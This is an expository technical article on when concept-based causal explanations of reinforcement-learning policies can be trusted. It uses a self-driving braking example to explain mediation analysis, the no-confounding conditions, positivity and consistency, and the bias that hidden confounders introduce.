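# No unmeasured confounding: when concept-based causal explanations of a learned policy can be trusted

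## What a causal explanation of a learned policy claims

A learned policy is a trained model that maps what it observes to an action. In a self-driving car, the observations include camera images and the car's speed, and the action is an amount of steering, throttle or brake. Engineers often obtain a policy by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the model towards behaviour that earns more reward. Nobody writes down the rules the policy ends up following. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual result as a neural network with many parameters, whose route from observation to action is not easy for people to follow intuitively.

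A concept-based explanation replaces that route with ordinary words, such as "the car braked because there was a stopped vehicle ahead." "Because" makes this a causal claim, which needs more evidence than a correlation between braking and stopped vehicles. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how correlation can mislead. A driving policy might activate a "passenger pickup" concept that has no effect on what the car does next. A bird classifier might register "has red plumage" on every picture of a cardinal but classify the bird by its crest. An explanation that cited the plumage would then be wrong, even though it matched every picture.

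### Labels and representations

The word "concept" covers two things that need separate names. A concept label is a tag that a person or script adds to the data, such as "stopped vehicle ahead" on a frame in a driving log. A concept representation is the number, or set of numbers, inside the network that its designers mean to stand for that concept. If a van double-parks in front of the car, the label for that frame is 1 whatever happens in the network. The representation may be 0.9, or 0.1 if the network failed to detect the van.

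Many designs use a single number per concept. Rountree and colleagues allow a vector, whose length encodes whether the concept is present and whose direction encodes how it appears in the situation. The vectors for a lorry jack-knifed across two lanes and a taxi at the kerb could then have the same length but different directions.

Designers normally compare the representation with the label and report the agreement as concept accuracy. This measures how well an observer can read the concept off the network, but even when it is high, the part of the network that controls the brakes may not use the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists the step from "one can decode the concept" to "the model computes with it" among the common gaps between evidence and claim in interpretability research.

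### Causes as equations

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Let A be how near the vehicle is, M the strength of the policy's "stopped vehicle" representation, and Y how hard the policy brakes. Let U be a relevant factor that nobody recorded, such as roadworks.

A structural causal model of this scene is a set of equations, one for each variable, that together fix what determines what. The general form is

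$$X_j := f_j(\mathrm{Pa}_j, \varepsilon_j)$$

where Pa stands for the direct causes of the variable within the model and ε for the outside influences on it, usually treated as noise. The colon is there because the equation runs one way only. The equation for M takes in the nearness of the vehicle (by way of the camera image) and perhaps the roadworks. The equation for Y takes in M and whatever else reaches the brakes. Harder braking does of course change the distance a moment later, so a model of a whole drive needs a fresh copy of each variable at every time step.

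An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves every other equation unchanged. A test engineer who parks a van on a closed track, twenty metres ahead of the car, replaces the equation for A with a constant. Researchers write the resulting distribution of braking as P(Y | do(A = near)) to distinguish it from P(Y | A = near), the distribution of braking over moments in ordinary traffic when a stopped vehicle happened to be near. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing sailors who happen to have eaten fruit, which prevents scurvy, with a whole crew ordered to eat it. In practice, an intervention can easily change other equations too. If the engineer also sets a warning triangle behind the van, she has changed two things, and either could cause the braking that follows.

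Kekić and colleagues use a milder kind of intervention, the shift intervention, which adds a small amount to a variable and otherwise leaves its equation unchanged.

A potential outcome is the value the outcome would take in one particular situation if somebody set a variable to a given value. Suppose the car braked hard behind a van at 14:03 on Tuesday. How hard it would have braked at that moment without the van is also a potential outcome, but one that nobody observed. Deng and colleagues ask a similar question, whether the car would have hit the one in front if it had not slowed down. With a structural causal model, an analyst can compute the answer by keeping every noise term at the value it had, replacing one equation, and running the rest again. Nobody can do this on a real road, but it is possible in a simulator. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya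 and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which the analyst can rewind an episode, change the state of the world, and run the episode forward from the same random seed.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. For example, roadworks stop traffic in front of the car, and their cones and narrowed lanes might also make the policy brake, whether or not a stopped vehicle is there. In a log from a city full of roadworks, braking would then coincide with stopped vehicles even if vehicles had no influence on the policy. If the model's equations omit such a common cause, its influence ends up in the noise terms, which are then no longer independent of one another.

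To identify a causal effect is to show that the available data are enough to compute it under stated assumptions. If the log had recorded roadworks, an analyst could compare near vehicles with far ones separately inside and outside roadworks, then average the two comparisons, weighted by how common roadworks are. This gives the effect of A on Y if roadworks are the only confounder. Without that record, a policy that brakes for vehicles and a policy that brakes for cones can produce the same log, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues describe this problem for language models. Activity in some layer may predict very well whether a model will refuse a request, but the prediction would be just as good if an earlier layer encoded some other concept that caused both the activity and the refusal.

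Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this vocabulary, sorts causal questions on a three-rung ladder, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. The lowest rung, association, covers whether braking and stopped vehicles occur together. The second, intervention, covers what happens to braking, on average, when somebody puts a stopped vehicle in the road. The top rung, the counterfactual, covers claims about a single case, such as "the car braked at 14:03 because of the van".

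In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This estimate is rough because they placed claims on the ladder by their verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use by convention and without causal intent. They attribute the gap between claims and evidence to immature terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

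### Treatment, mediator and outcome

Explanations of this kind have up to three roles. The treatment is the variable whose change supposedly affects the outcome, the outcome is what we want to explain, and a mediator is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. In the driving example, these are A, Y and M respectively.

The total effect is the change in braking when the stopped vehicle goes from far to near. The indirect effect is the part, if any, that passes through the "stopped vehicle" representation, M. It is how much harder the policy brakes when the vehicle stays far away but M is set to the strength it would have had with the vehicle near. The direct effect is the part that bypasses M. It is how much harder the policy brakes when the vehicle is brought near but M is held at the strength it had with the vehicle far. A policy that also reacts to a raw distance reading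 would still brake to some degree in this case.

A direct effect is direct only relative to the named mediator, which it bypasses. Naming another mediator along its route can make the same effect indirect. The direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total effect. If the brakes respond to a particular combination of nearness and representation, measuring both effects from the same starting point leaves a remainder.

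The indirect effect refers to a situation that never occurs, because no drive contains a far vehicle together with the representation that a near one would have produced. Herlau and Larsen (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, point out that one cannot estimate such a quantity in general, though for certain causal diagrams it reduces to a formula in ordinary averages. They used this formula to have a learning algorithm search for the mediator with the largest effect, whereas most people name a mediator first and then measure its effect.

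Their test bed is a small grid world called DoorKey, in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. The outcome Y is the return, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The treatment is the choice between two policies. Policy a has trained for the reward in the usual way. Policy b has trained to make some event Z happen, and hands control back to policy a as soon as it does. Z is the mediator and records whether the event took place at any point in the episode. Nobody tells the algorithm what the event should be. It adjusts its definition of Z to make the natural indirect effect as large as possible:

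$$\mathrm{NIE} = \big(E[Y \mid Z{=}1, a] - E[Y \mid Z{=}0, a]\big) \times \big(P(Z{=}1 \mid b) - P(Z{=}1 \mid a)\big)$$

The first factor is large when episodes with the event go better than episodes without it. The second is large when an agent that aims for the event can bring it about more often than the ordinary policy does. Because the factors multiply, their product is small for useless definitions of the event. If Z were "reached the goal", the first factor would be as large as possible, but policies a and b would have the same target, so the second factor would be zero. If Z were easy to cause but irrelevant to success, the first factor would be small.

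The event the algorithm chose tracked the opening of the door fairly well. Under policy a, the agent reached the goal in 41% of the episodes with the event and in none of those without it, and policy b produced the event 79% of the time. Herlau and Larsen also trained an ordinary classifier to tell successful episodes from failures. Its version of Z separated them about equally well, with 56% success when the event occurred and 13% when it didn't. But a policy trained to produce that Z did so in only 27% of episodes, no more often than the baseline. So a variable can predict success without being something the agent can influence.

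The effects are small. Policy a succeeds 24% of the time, and since it never succeeds without the event, the event must occur in about 59% of its episodes, which puts the indirect effect at roughly 0.08. Switching to policy b raises success to 30%, a gain not much larger than its uncertainty. Interpreting Z as a mediating cause also depends on the diagram Herlau and Larsen chose, as they acknowledge in general terms. A maze in which the key, door and goal are close together plausibly makes both the event and the reward more likely, but the diagram has no node for the maze's layout. Their value estimates do take the starting position as an input, which partly addresses this concern.

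### Three claims in one sentence

"The car braked because of the stopped vehicle" can be short for three different claims, and people slide between them easily.

A model-level claim is that a representation inside the network drives its output. For example, raising M by hand while the camera image stayed the same would make the policy brake harder. A world-level claim is that a feature of the environment drives what the agent does. One can test this without examining the network, by putting a van on the road and watching the car. The mediated claim, which combines the two, is that the van makes the car brake by raising M.

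The model-level claim can be true when the world-level claim is false. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a real self-driving car whose policy had a concept named "Approaching stopped vehicle". The car once braked when no such vehicle was there. If the concept's representation produced that braking, an engineer who said "the stopped-vehicle concept made it brake" would be right about the network, but a passenger who concluded from this that there was a stopped vehicle ahead would be wrong.

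It can go the other way round. The same car stopped for a cyclist while its cyclist concept stayed below 1%, because a backup system did the stopping. The cyclist caused the stop, and the concept had nothing to do with it. (Kenny and colleagues do not sort their cases under these headings. They call their explanations causally faithful, and they argue for this from the way the network is built, without overwriting the concept to see what changes.)

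The first two claims can also both be true while the mediated one is false. Suppose that by day a nearby van raises M, but the brakes respond only to a distance sensor. At night the camera picks up little, so a van does not change M, but the brakes do respond to M when something else raises it. Averaged over day and night, vans raise M, higher M causes harder braking, and vans make the car brake, yet vans never make it brake through M. Two sound experiments, one on each link, would not reveal this unless they were run under the same conditions.

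Rountree and colleagues make only model-level claims. They discuss the effects of concepts on the network's output and leave effects in the process that generates the data to future work. Their network is a concept bottleneck, which computes its output only from the concept representations, so no influence of the input can bypass them as a group. But this doesn't determine which representation carries the influence of a van. A nearby van might raise a "red light ahead" concept, which then makes the car brake.

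People need different claims for different tasks. A developer who wants to repair the network can do a lot with model-level claims, while an accident investigator mostly wants to know whether the van affected the braking. A driver who sees "braking: stopped vehicle" on a dashboard is likely to read it as the mediated claim, that the vehicle caused the braking through the network's representation of it. This claim is the hardest to justify because roadworks could be a common cause of the vehicle and the braking, of the vehicle and the representation, or of the representation and the braking.

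### How published work fills the roles

The causes and effects often differ quite a lot between studies that use the same vocabulary. Déletang and colleagues placed agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. The floor type was correlated with the pill's position, and they changed each separately to learn which one the agent followed. Kekić and colleagues randomly perturbed a policy's actions just before execution and recorded the effect on its total reward.

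| Work | Treatment | Mediator | Outcome | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déletang and colleagues | Floor type, or position of the reward | None | The end of the maze the agent chooses | World-level |
| Herlau and Larsen | Choice between two policies | An event in the environment, such as the door opening | Return | World-level, with a mediator in the environment |
| Kekić and colleagues | Small random shifts to the policy's actions | A learned summary of states and actions | Cumulative reward | World-level, about what the actions lead to |
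| Rountree and colleagues | A flipped concept label | The representation of that concept | The network's output | Model-level |

The choice of treatment determines which question an explanation can answer. Only Déletang and colleagues directly ask which feature of the surroundings an agent responds to. Herlau and Larsen compare two policies, so their result does little to explain why either policy takes a given action. Kekić and colleagues use a treatment that comes after the policy has chosen its action. It helps explain why some episodes earn more reward than others, but it bears on the policy's choices only through the policy's reactions to new states that a shifted action leads to.

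The fourth treatment, flipping a concept label, is the strangest because the label is an annotation, not an input to the network when it runs. Flipping it changes the annotation but leaves the scene as it was. Rountree and colleagues give the flip a meaning by using a second model, trained on the network's representations. They sample a representation typical of the opposite label from this model, substitute it for the original, and observe how the output changes. In the driving example, this amounts to leaving the van where it is and giving M a value typical of an empty road.

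## The three no-confounding conditions and the error each violation causes

In all four of these studies, the researchers changed the treatment themselves, which an accident investigator usually can't do. She has a log of every time the car approached another vehicle, showing how near a stopped vehicle was (A), how strongly the "stopped vehicle" representation responded (M) and how hard the policy braked (Y). She also has any other conditions that were recorded, such as weather, time of day and roadworks (C). Whether she can estimate the direct and indirect effects from these records depends mostly on what is missing from C.

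### The conditions

Let Y(a, m) be how hard the policy would brake in a given approach if somebody set the nearness to a and the representation to m. Let M(a) be the strength the representation would have if somebody set the nearness to a. The investigator needs three independence conditions:

$$\text{Treatment–outcome:}\quad Y(a,m) \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid C$$

$$\text{Mediator–outcome:}\quad Y(a,m) \perp\!\!\!\perp M \mid A, C$$

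$$\text{Treatment–mediator:}\quad M(a) \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid C$$

The double symbol means "is independent of", and the bar means "among approaches with the same".

The treatment–outcome condition requires that, among approaches with identical C, the vehicle's actual nearness is independent of how hard the policy would brake if every approach were given the same nearness and the same representation strength. Roadworks violate this condition if they stop the traffic ahead and their cones also trigger the brakes by a route other than M. The policy would then brake harder in the approaches with a near vehicle regardless of how near the vehicle was.

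The mediator–outcome condition concerns approaches with the same C and the same nearness but different values of M, such as 0.9 in some and 0.3 in others. It requires that this difference in M be unrelated to any other cause of braking. The condition fails if the detector partly mistakes cones for a vehicle and the policy also brakes for cones through a path that bypasses M, because approaches with a high M are then more likely to contain cones.

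The treatment–mediator condition has the same form as the treatment–outcome one, with the representation M in place of the brakes. The real nearness must not predict how strongly M would respond if nearness were set to a given value. Roadworks violate this condition if they stop traffic, which affects the real nearness, and their cones also raise M.

These conditions are statements about potential outcomes, but people easily misread them as statements about the recorded variables. Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders*, write the mediator–outcome condition correctly in symbols, then paraphrase it as the mediator being independent of the outcome given treatment and covariates. Taken literally, that would mean the concept has no effect on the brakes. The condition allows the recorded M and Y to be related, however strongly, but excludes a relation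 between M and how the policy would have braked at a fixed value of M.

The equations of a structural causal model also show where the three conditions come from. When C is included in every equation, A, M and Y each have a noise term for whatever C leaves out. If the three noise terms are independent, all three conditions hold. Each condition corresponds to one pair of variables, and a hidden factor that affects both variables in a pair breaks the condition for that pair. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, give the version without a mediator, in which independent unobserved factors imply that the treatment is "ignorable". Ignorability is also called unconfoundedness or exchangeability.

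Cinelli and colleagues also stress that assumptions of this kind are untestable and rest on knowledge of the subject. They say causal researchers often assume, without enough justification, that they have measured every relevant confounder. For a driving policy, these assumptions rest on knowledge of roads and of what the network can pick up from an image, and few people know much about the latter.

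### Positivity and consistency

Independence is of no use if the log lacks the cases to compare. Positivity is the requirement that, for every C that occurs, each nearness can occur, and that at each nearness every representation strength under comparison can occur too:

$$P(A=a \mid C) > 0, \qquad P(M=m \mid A=a, C) > 0$$

Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* that an analyst can check this condition by looking in the data for kinds of case that never received the treatment. Their running example is a fictional programme for psychiatric patients that includes group sessions. If no patient with limited mobility could attend, the data can't show what the programme would do for such patients.

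With concepts, the second half of the requirement is the hard part to meet. Estimating the indirect effect requires approaches in which the vehicle is far away but the representation is as strong as it would be for a near vehicle. An accurate detector rarely produces such cases, and a perfect one never does. So the better M tracks A, the harder it is to separate their effects using a log. The analyst then has to assume a shape for the relationship, such as a straight line, and use it to estimate what would happen in cases that never occurred.

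Recording more can make this worse. Putting the whole camera image into C should satisfy the independence conditions, since the policy can hardly react to something its camera didn't pick up, but it normally leaves nothing to compare. The network computes M from the image, so two approaches with the same image normally have the same M. The investigator needs a C detailed enough to include every common cause but coarse enough to let M vary. That variation has to come from something in the scene, perhaps the angle of the van or the colour of its paint, and she is assuming that it doesn't affect the braking except through M.

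Consistency connects potential outcomes to the log. Where the nearness was a and the representation was m, the recorded braking is Y(a, m), and where the nearness was a, the recorded representation is M(a). Consistency fails if the effect of a value depends on how the value came about. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, explain that the outcome must respond the same way to a mediator value whether somebody assigned it or it arose naturally from the treatment. A reading of 0.9 that a van produced and a 0.9 that an engineer typed in could easily have different effects on braking, because the van also changes the activations around M.

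Consistency also fails when the treatment of one case affects the outcome of another. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of vaccination, which also protects the vaccinated person's neighbours. Consecutive video frames have the same problem, because braking in one frame changes the distance in the next. The investigator's log therefore has one row per approach rather than per frame.

### From frequencies to effects

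With these assumptions the investigator can replace quantities that nobody observed with averages from the log. Start with the average braking at an imposed nearness a and representation m, among approaches with C = c:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a,m) \mid C{=}c] &= E[Y(a,m) \mid A{=}a, C{=}c] \\
&= E[Y(a,m) \mid A{=}a, M{=}m, C{=}c] \\
&= E[Y \mid A{=}a, M{=}m, C{=}c]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line uses the treatment–outcome condition. If the real nearness is independent of Y(a, m), the approaches that really had nearness a are a representative sample of all approaches. The second line uses the mediator–outcome condition to narrow the sample further to approaches that also had representation m. In these approaches the imposed values are the real ones, so by consistency she can replace Y(a, m) with the recorded Y. Positivity guarantees that there are such approaches to average over.

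She treats the representation in the same way, with the treatment–mediator condition for the first step and consistency for the second:

$$P(M(a){=}m \mid C{=}c) = P(M(a){=}m \mid A{=}a, C{=}c) = P(M{=}m \mid A{=}a, C{=}c)$$

Now she can put the pieces together. For the indirect effect, she keeps the vehicle far away and switches the representation from the distribution it has with far vehicles to the one it has with near vehicles:

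$$\text{Indirect} = \sum_{c}\sum_{m} E[Y \mid \text{far}, m, c]\,\big(P(m \mid \text{near}, c) - P(m \mid \text{far}, c)\big)\,P(c)$$

For the direct effect, she moves the vehicle and leaves the representation with its far-vehicle distribution:

$$\text{Direct} = \sum_{c}\sum_{m} \big(E[Y \mid \text{near}, m, c] - E[Y \mid \text{far}, m, c]\big)\,P(m \mid \text{far}, c)\,P(c)$$

Both formulas redraw the representation M at random from a distribution. She needs one more condition to interpret them as natural effects, in which each approach gets the exact M it would have had.

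Suppose M is either on or off, Y is whether the policy brakes hard, and C contains only roadworks. Here is an invented log.

| | Clear road | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all approaches | 75% | 25% |
| Vehicle near | 20% | 80% |
| M on, when the vehicle is near | 80% | 90% |
| M on, when the vehicle is far | 20% | 50% |
| Hard braking: vehicle far, M off | 10% | 40% |
| Hard braking: vehicle far, M on | 30% | 60% |
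| Hard braking: vehicle near, M off | 40% | 70% |
| Hard braking: vehicle near, M on | 60% | 90% |

On a clear road with the vehicle far away, hard braking is 20 percentage points more common with M on than with M off. A near vehicle raises the share of approaches with M on by 60 points, so the indirect effect on a clear road is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 points. In roadworks a near vehicle raises that share by 40 points, so the indirect effect is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 points. The average indirect effect, weighted by how common each kind of road is, is 11 points. The direct effect is 30 points on both kinds of road, so the total effect is 41 points.

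If the log didn't record roadworks, an investigator would compare all near vehicles with all far ones. She would find hard braking in 74.3% of the near cases and 16.8% of the far ones, a gap of 57.5 points. Roadworks account for 16.5 of those points, because they are more common when the vehicle is near.

### Where the conditions come from

Researchers used mediation analysis long before anyone had worked out when its results were causal. According to Imai and colleagues, the popular method came from two psychologists, Baron and Kenny, in 1986. It uses one regression to estimate the effect of the treatment on the mediator and another to estimate the effect of the mediator on the outcome with the treatment held fixed, then multiplies the two estimates to get the mediated effect. By 2010 Baron and Kenny's article had more than 17,000 citations, but the psychologists who extended the method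 had paid little attention to the conditions it needs.

The formal work began in epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that the most common way of estimating a direct effect, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives an example of the kind of question they had in mind, which is what fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure. Robins and Greenland called this kind of direct effect "pure", and Pearl later renamed it "natural" but kept the definition.

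Along with that renaming, Pearl (2013) proved in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, that non-experimental data are enough to compute the effect if some set of covariates meets three requirements. The first two are that, given those covariates, the data determine the distribution of the outcome when treatment and mediator are set to chosen values, and the distribution of the mediator when treatment is set. The conditions above are the usual way to meet these two requirements. The third is the further condition for natural effects, that the potential outcome is independent of a potential mediator value that may belong to a different treatment.

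Pearl conceded that people can judge such an independence meaningfully only when it is expressed in structural form. Imai and colleagues offered a version that is easier to think about, called sequential ignorability. The treatment must be as good as random given the covariates, and the mediator must be as good as random given the treatment and the covariates. The first half covers both the treatment–outcome and treatment–mediator conditions. The second half is a slightly stronger form of the mediator–outcome condition, strong enough to cover natural effects. Imai and colleagues also showed that Baron and Kenny's product is a causal effect if sequential ignorability holds and the equations are linear.

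The ideas were already standard by the time researchers applied them to concept-based explanation. Rountree and colleagues assume "standard ignorability conditions" and cite, among other works, VanderWeele's 2015 book on mediation.

### Which claim needs which condition

Few claims need all the no-confounding conditions. Nguyen and colleagues examine the possible effects one at a time and find that several common ones need weaker assumptions than the literature usually requires. The requirements for the stopped vehicle example are as follows.

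| Claim | Treatment–outcome | Mediator–outcome | Treatment–mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearer vehicle raises the representation | | | Needed |
| A nearer vehicle makes the car brake (total effect) | Needed | | Needed |
| At the nearness that occurred, a stronger representation makes the policy brake | | Needed | |
| A nearer vehicle makes the car brake even with the representation fixed at a chosen value | Needed | Needed | |
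| A nearer vehicle makes the car brake through the representation | Needed | Needed | Needed |

A common cause of A and M is also a common cause of A and Y, because anything that raises M also affects the brakes through M. This is why the second row involves the total effect, even though that effect isn't defined in terms of the representation.

The conditions also need to hold only for the values being compared. An investigator who asks what a strong representation does when the vehicle is far away needs M to be as good as random among approaches with a far vehicle, but it need not be among those with a near one.

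Randomisation is the standard way to satisfy a no-confounding condition without recording the confounders. If a test engineer sets the van's distance at random, no feature of the scene can cause A, so the treatment–outcome and treatment–mediator conditions hold by design. The mediator–outcome condition can still fail, because M is not randomised and the network still computes it from the scene, including the cones. Robins and Greenland showed that this difficulty persists even in a randomised crossover trial, where each patient takes both treatments in turn. The equivalent for a driving policy is a simulator that replays the same approach with the van near and then far. This gives the braking and the value of M at each distance, but it never shows the braking for a far van combined with the M of a near one.

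A study that Imai and colleagues reanalysed has exactly this weakness. In 1997 the political scientists Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed 136 students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, chosen at random. One framed the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report lowered tolerance for the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Under sequential ignorability, 0.51 of that passed through how much the students cared about public order, which is nearly all of it. But nobody randomised how much they cared. Conservative students might care more about order and also be more sympathetic to the Klan. In that case the true mediated effect would be even more negative than the estimate, so a hidden confounder doesn't always flatter the mediator. (The total effect is itself uncertain, with a confidence interval that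 includes zero.)

Randomising the treatment doesn't guarantee the mediator–outcome condition, but a network's architecture can. In the concept bottleneck of Rountree and colleagues, cones can influence the output only by changing concept representations, and the analyst has a record of all these representations. The condition therefore holds by construction.

This guarantee does not cover a single concept studied alone, because the representations left out of the analysis become hidden factors. It covers only the network's own output. In the real car that Kenny and colleagues described, a backup system could stop the car, so its braking had causes outside the network.

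### A worked example

A small linear model shows how large the errors can get. Suppose the true equations are

$$M = 0.5A + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = 0.3A + 0.4M + \text{noise}$$

where every noise term has variance 1, and A is itself pure noise unless something else drives it. Moving the vehicle one unit nearer adds 0.3 to the braking directly. It also raises M by 0.5, and each unit of M adds 0.4, so the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The total effect is 0.5, and the concept carries 40% of it.

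We now add a hidden factor U, also of variance 1, which could represent the number of cones. U enters two of the three equations at a time, with coefficient 1. An analyst who has no record of U uses Baron and Kenny's method, regressing M on A and then Y on both A and M.

All the errors arise because the regression omits U, so the coefficients on A and M pick up the part of U's effect that those variables predict. Replacing U in the true equation with its best linear prediction from the remaining variables gives these coefficients.

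**Cones behind the vehicle and the braking.** Here A = U + noise, and U also appears in the equation for Y. A has variance 2, half of it from U, so the best guess of U is 0.5A. M adds nothing to the guess, because it depends on U only through A. The regression for Y becomes

$$Y \approx 0.3A + 0.4M + 0.5A = 0.8A + 0.4M$$

The regression of M on A still gives 0.5. The analyst reports a direct effect of 0.8, an indirect effect of 0.2 and a total effect of 1.0.

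She would expect a van on a clear road to cause twice as much extra braking as it does. She would also expect most of the response (0.8 out of 1.0) to remain if a fault froze the representation, when only 0.3 would remain. The estimate of the indirect effect is correct here because, at any given nearness, approaches with a high M have no more cones than those with a low M. It could still be wrong if cones changed how strongly the policy responds to M.

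**Cones behind the vehicle and the representation.** Again A = U + noise, but now U appears in the equation for M. The best guess of U is still 0.5A, which gives

$$M \approx 0.5A + 0.5A = 1.0A$$

U has no separate term in the equation for Y, so the regression gives the correct coefficients, 0.3 and 0.4. The direct effect is 0.3, the indirect effect is 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the total is 0.7.

The analyst now overrates the detector. She expects a van that comes one unit nearer to raise the representation by 1.0 and the braking by 0.7, but on a clear road it raises each by only 0.5. A developer who trusted her figures might decide the detector needed no further work. Her model-level claim is still correct, because a unit of M does add 0.4 to the braking. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) uses a similar asymmetry to test whether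 a treatment works entirely through a mediator. The test allows for common causes of the treatment and the mediator, but not of the mediator and the outcome.

**Cones behind the representation and the braking.** This time the engineer draws the van's distance by lot, so U has no influence on A. It appears in the equations for M and Y. The part of M that A doesn't explain is M − 0.5A, which equals U plus noise and has variance 2. The best guess of U is half of it, 0.5M − 0.25A. Then

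$$Y \approx 0.3A + 0.4M + 0.5M - 0.25A = 0.05A + 0.9M$$

The regression of M on A gives the correct 0.5. The direct effect comes out at 0.05, the indirect effect at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the total at 0.5.

| Hidden factor behind | Direct | Indirect | Total | Concept's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the truth) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Vehicle and braking | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 20% |
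| Vehicle and representation | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 57% |
| Representation and braking | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 90% |

M gets too much credit in the last row because a high M is partly a sign of cones. Cones also lower the estimated direct effect. If two approaches have the same M but the vehicle is near in one and far in the other, something other than the vehicle must have raised M in the second. Often it was cones, which also add to the braking. The far-vehicle approach therefore has more braking than the vehicle's distance would suggest, which hides most of the direct effect. Robins and Greenland warned that adjusting for an intermediate variable can cause this bias.

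For explanations, this is the most misleading of the three errors because the estimated total effect is correct. An engineer could check the analysis by putting more vans on the track at random distances, and the average response would match the predicted 0.5. But the explanation "it brakes for vehicles because of its stopped-vehicle concept" attributes 90% of the effect to the concept instead of 40%.

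The mistake shows up when someone acts on the explanation. Suppose a developer improves the detector so that a nearer vehicle raises M by 1.0 instead of 0.5. Based on the regression, she expects the total response to rise to 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95, but it rises only to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the car brakes less than she planned. If instead the camera stops picking up vehicles at night, M no longer responds to them. She then expects the car's response to a van to be only 0.05, but it is 0.3.

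The same arithmetic can make an inert concept look important. If M has no effect on the braking and the vehicle's direct effect is the full 0.5, the regression with the same hidden cones gives M a coefficient of 0.5 and A a coefficient of 0.25, so half of the total effect appears to run through M. The error can also go the other way. If the hidden factor raises M but reduces the braking by the same amount, the original model yields a coefficient of −0.1 on M, and the analyst would conclude that the stopped-vehicle concept makes the car brake slightly less. Rain might do this if reflections confused the detector and the policy braked gently on wet roads.

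More data would not reveal any of this. A second policy could have no hidden factor and follow Y = 0.05A + 0.9M + noise, with noise of variance 2 in M and 1.5 in Y. If all the noise is normally distributed, its logs would have exactly the same statistics as those of the policy with hidden cones, though the concept matters more than twice as much in one policy as in the other. Imai and colleagues prove more generally that, in a linear model with a randomised treatment that affects the mediator, the data alone are compatible with an indirect effect of any size and either sign. They therefore ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result.

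Some researchers try to reconstruct the hidden factor instead. Cheng and colleagues infer it from proxies, recorded variables that are noisy traces of it, and acknowledge that the reconstruction is a weak basis for conclusive causal claims. Yuan and Qu (2023), in *De-confounding causal inference using latent multiple-mediator pathways*, need no separate proxies. They use several mediators at once, because a factor behind all of them should leave a shared pattern. Their method might suit a network with dozens of concept representations, each of which might carry some trace of the cones, but it requires the mediators to be independent of one another given the treatment and the hidden factor. A network usually computes its concept representations from the same earlier layers, and Rountree and colleagues note that common operations inside networks make concept activations depend on one another.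 A shared pattern could then come from the network's own computations rather than from the cones.

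## Choosing the effect to estimate when concepts influence one another

The investigator's log contained one concept, but a driving policy usually has many. Besides "stopped vehicle", it may have concepts for hazard lights, wet roads and red lights. One concept can influence another, and several can depend on the same earlier layer. The question "How much of the braking went through the stopped-vehicle concept?" then has more than one reasonable meaning, and the answers can differ a lot even with unlimited data.

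### Ways to hold a concept still

Each definition of a direct effect compares braking with the vehicle near and with it far. They differ in what happens to the representation M in the meantime. The controlled direct effect fixes M at one chosen value m in every approach:

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = E[Y(\text{near}, m)] - E[Y(\text{far}, m)]$$

The controlled direct effect is how much a van would still change the policy's action if an engineer held the mediating concept fixed at m. A developer needs to know this before disabling a faulty detector.

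Subtracting this from the total effect doesn't always give the indirect effect. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) gives a counterexample. In a driving version of it, a "wet road" concept is on in 30% of approaches, wherever the van is, and the policy brakes for a near vehicle only when the concept is on. The total effect is 30 percentage points. With the concept fixed at off, the effect is zero, so the subtraction attributes all 30 points to the wet-road concept, even though the van never changes that concept. The subtraction can't distinguish a concept that carries the van's influence from one that only changes how strongly the policy responds to the van.

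Natural effects let M take the value it would have had in that particular approach, with the vehicle at a stated distance:

$$\mathrm{NDE} = E[Y(\text{near}, M(\text{far}))] - E[Y(\text{far}, M(\text{far}))]$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[Y(\text{near}, M(\text{near}))] - E[Y(\text{near}, M(\text{far}))]$$

These are the direct and indirect effects from the original driving example, except that the indirect effect is measured with the vehicle near, so the two add up to the total effect. They are probably closest to what people mean by "through the concept", because they measure the van's influence within each approach.

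Interventional effects give up on following individual approaches. Let G(a) be a random draw from the distribution that M has at nearness a, among approaches with the same recorded conditions C. Then

$$\mathrm{IDE} = E[Y(\text{near}, G(\text{far}))] - E[Y(\text{far}, G(\text{far}))]$$

$$\mathrm{IIE} = E[Y(\text{near}, G(\text{near}))] - E[Y(\text{near}, G(\text{far}))]$$

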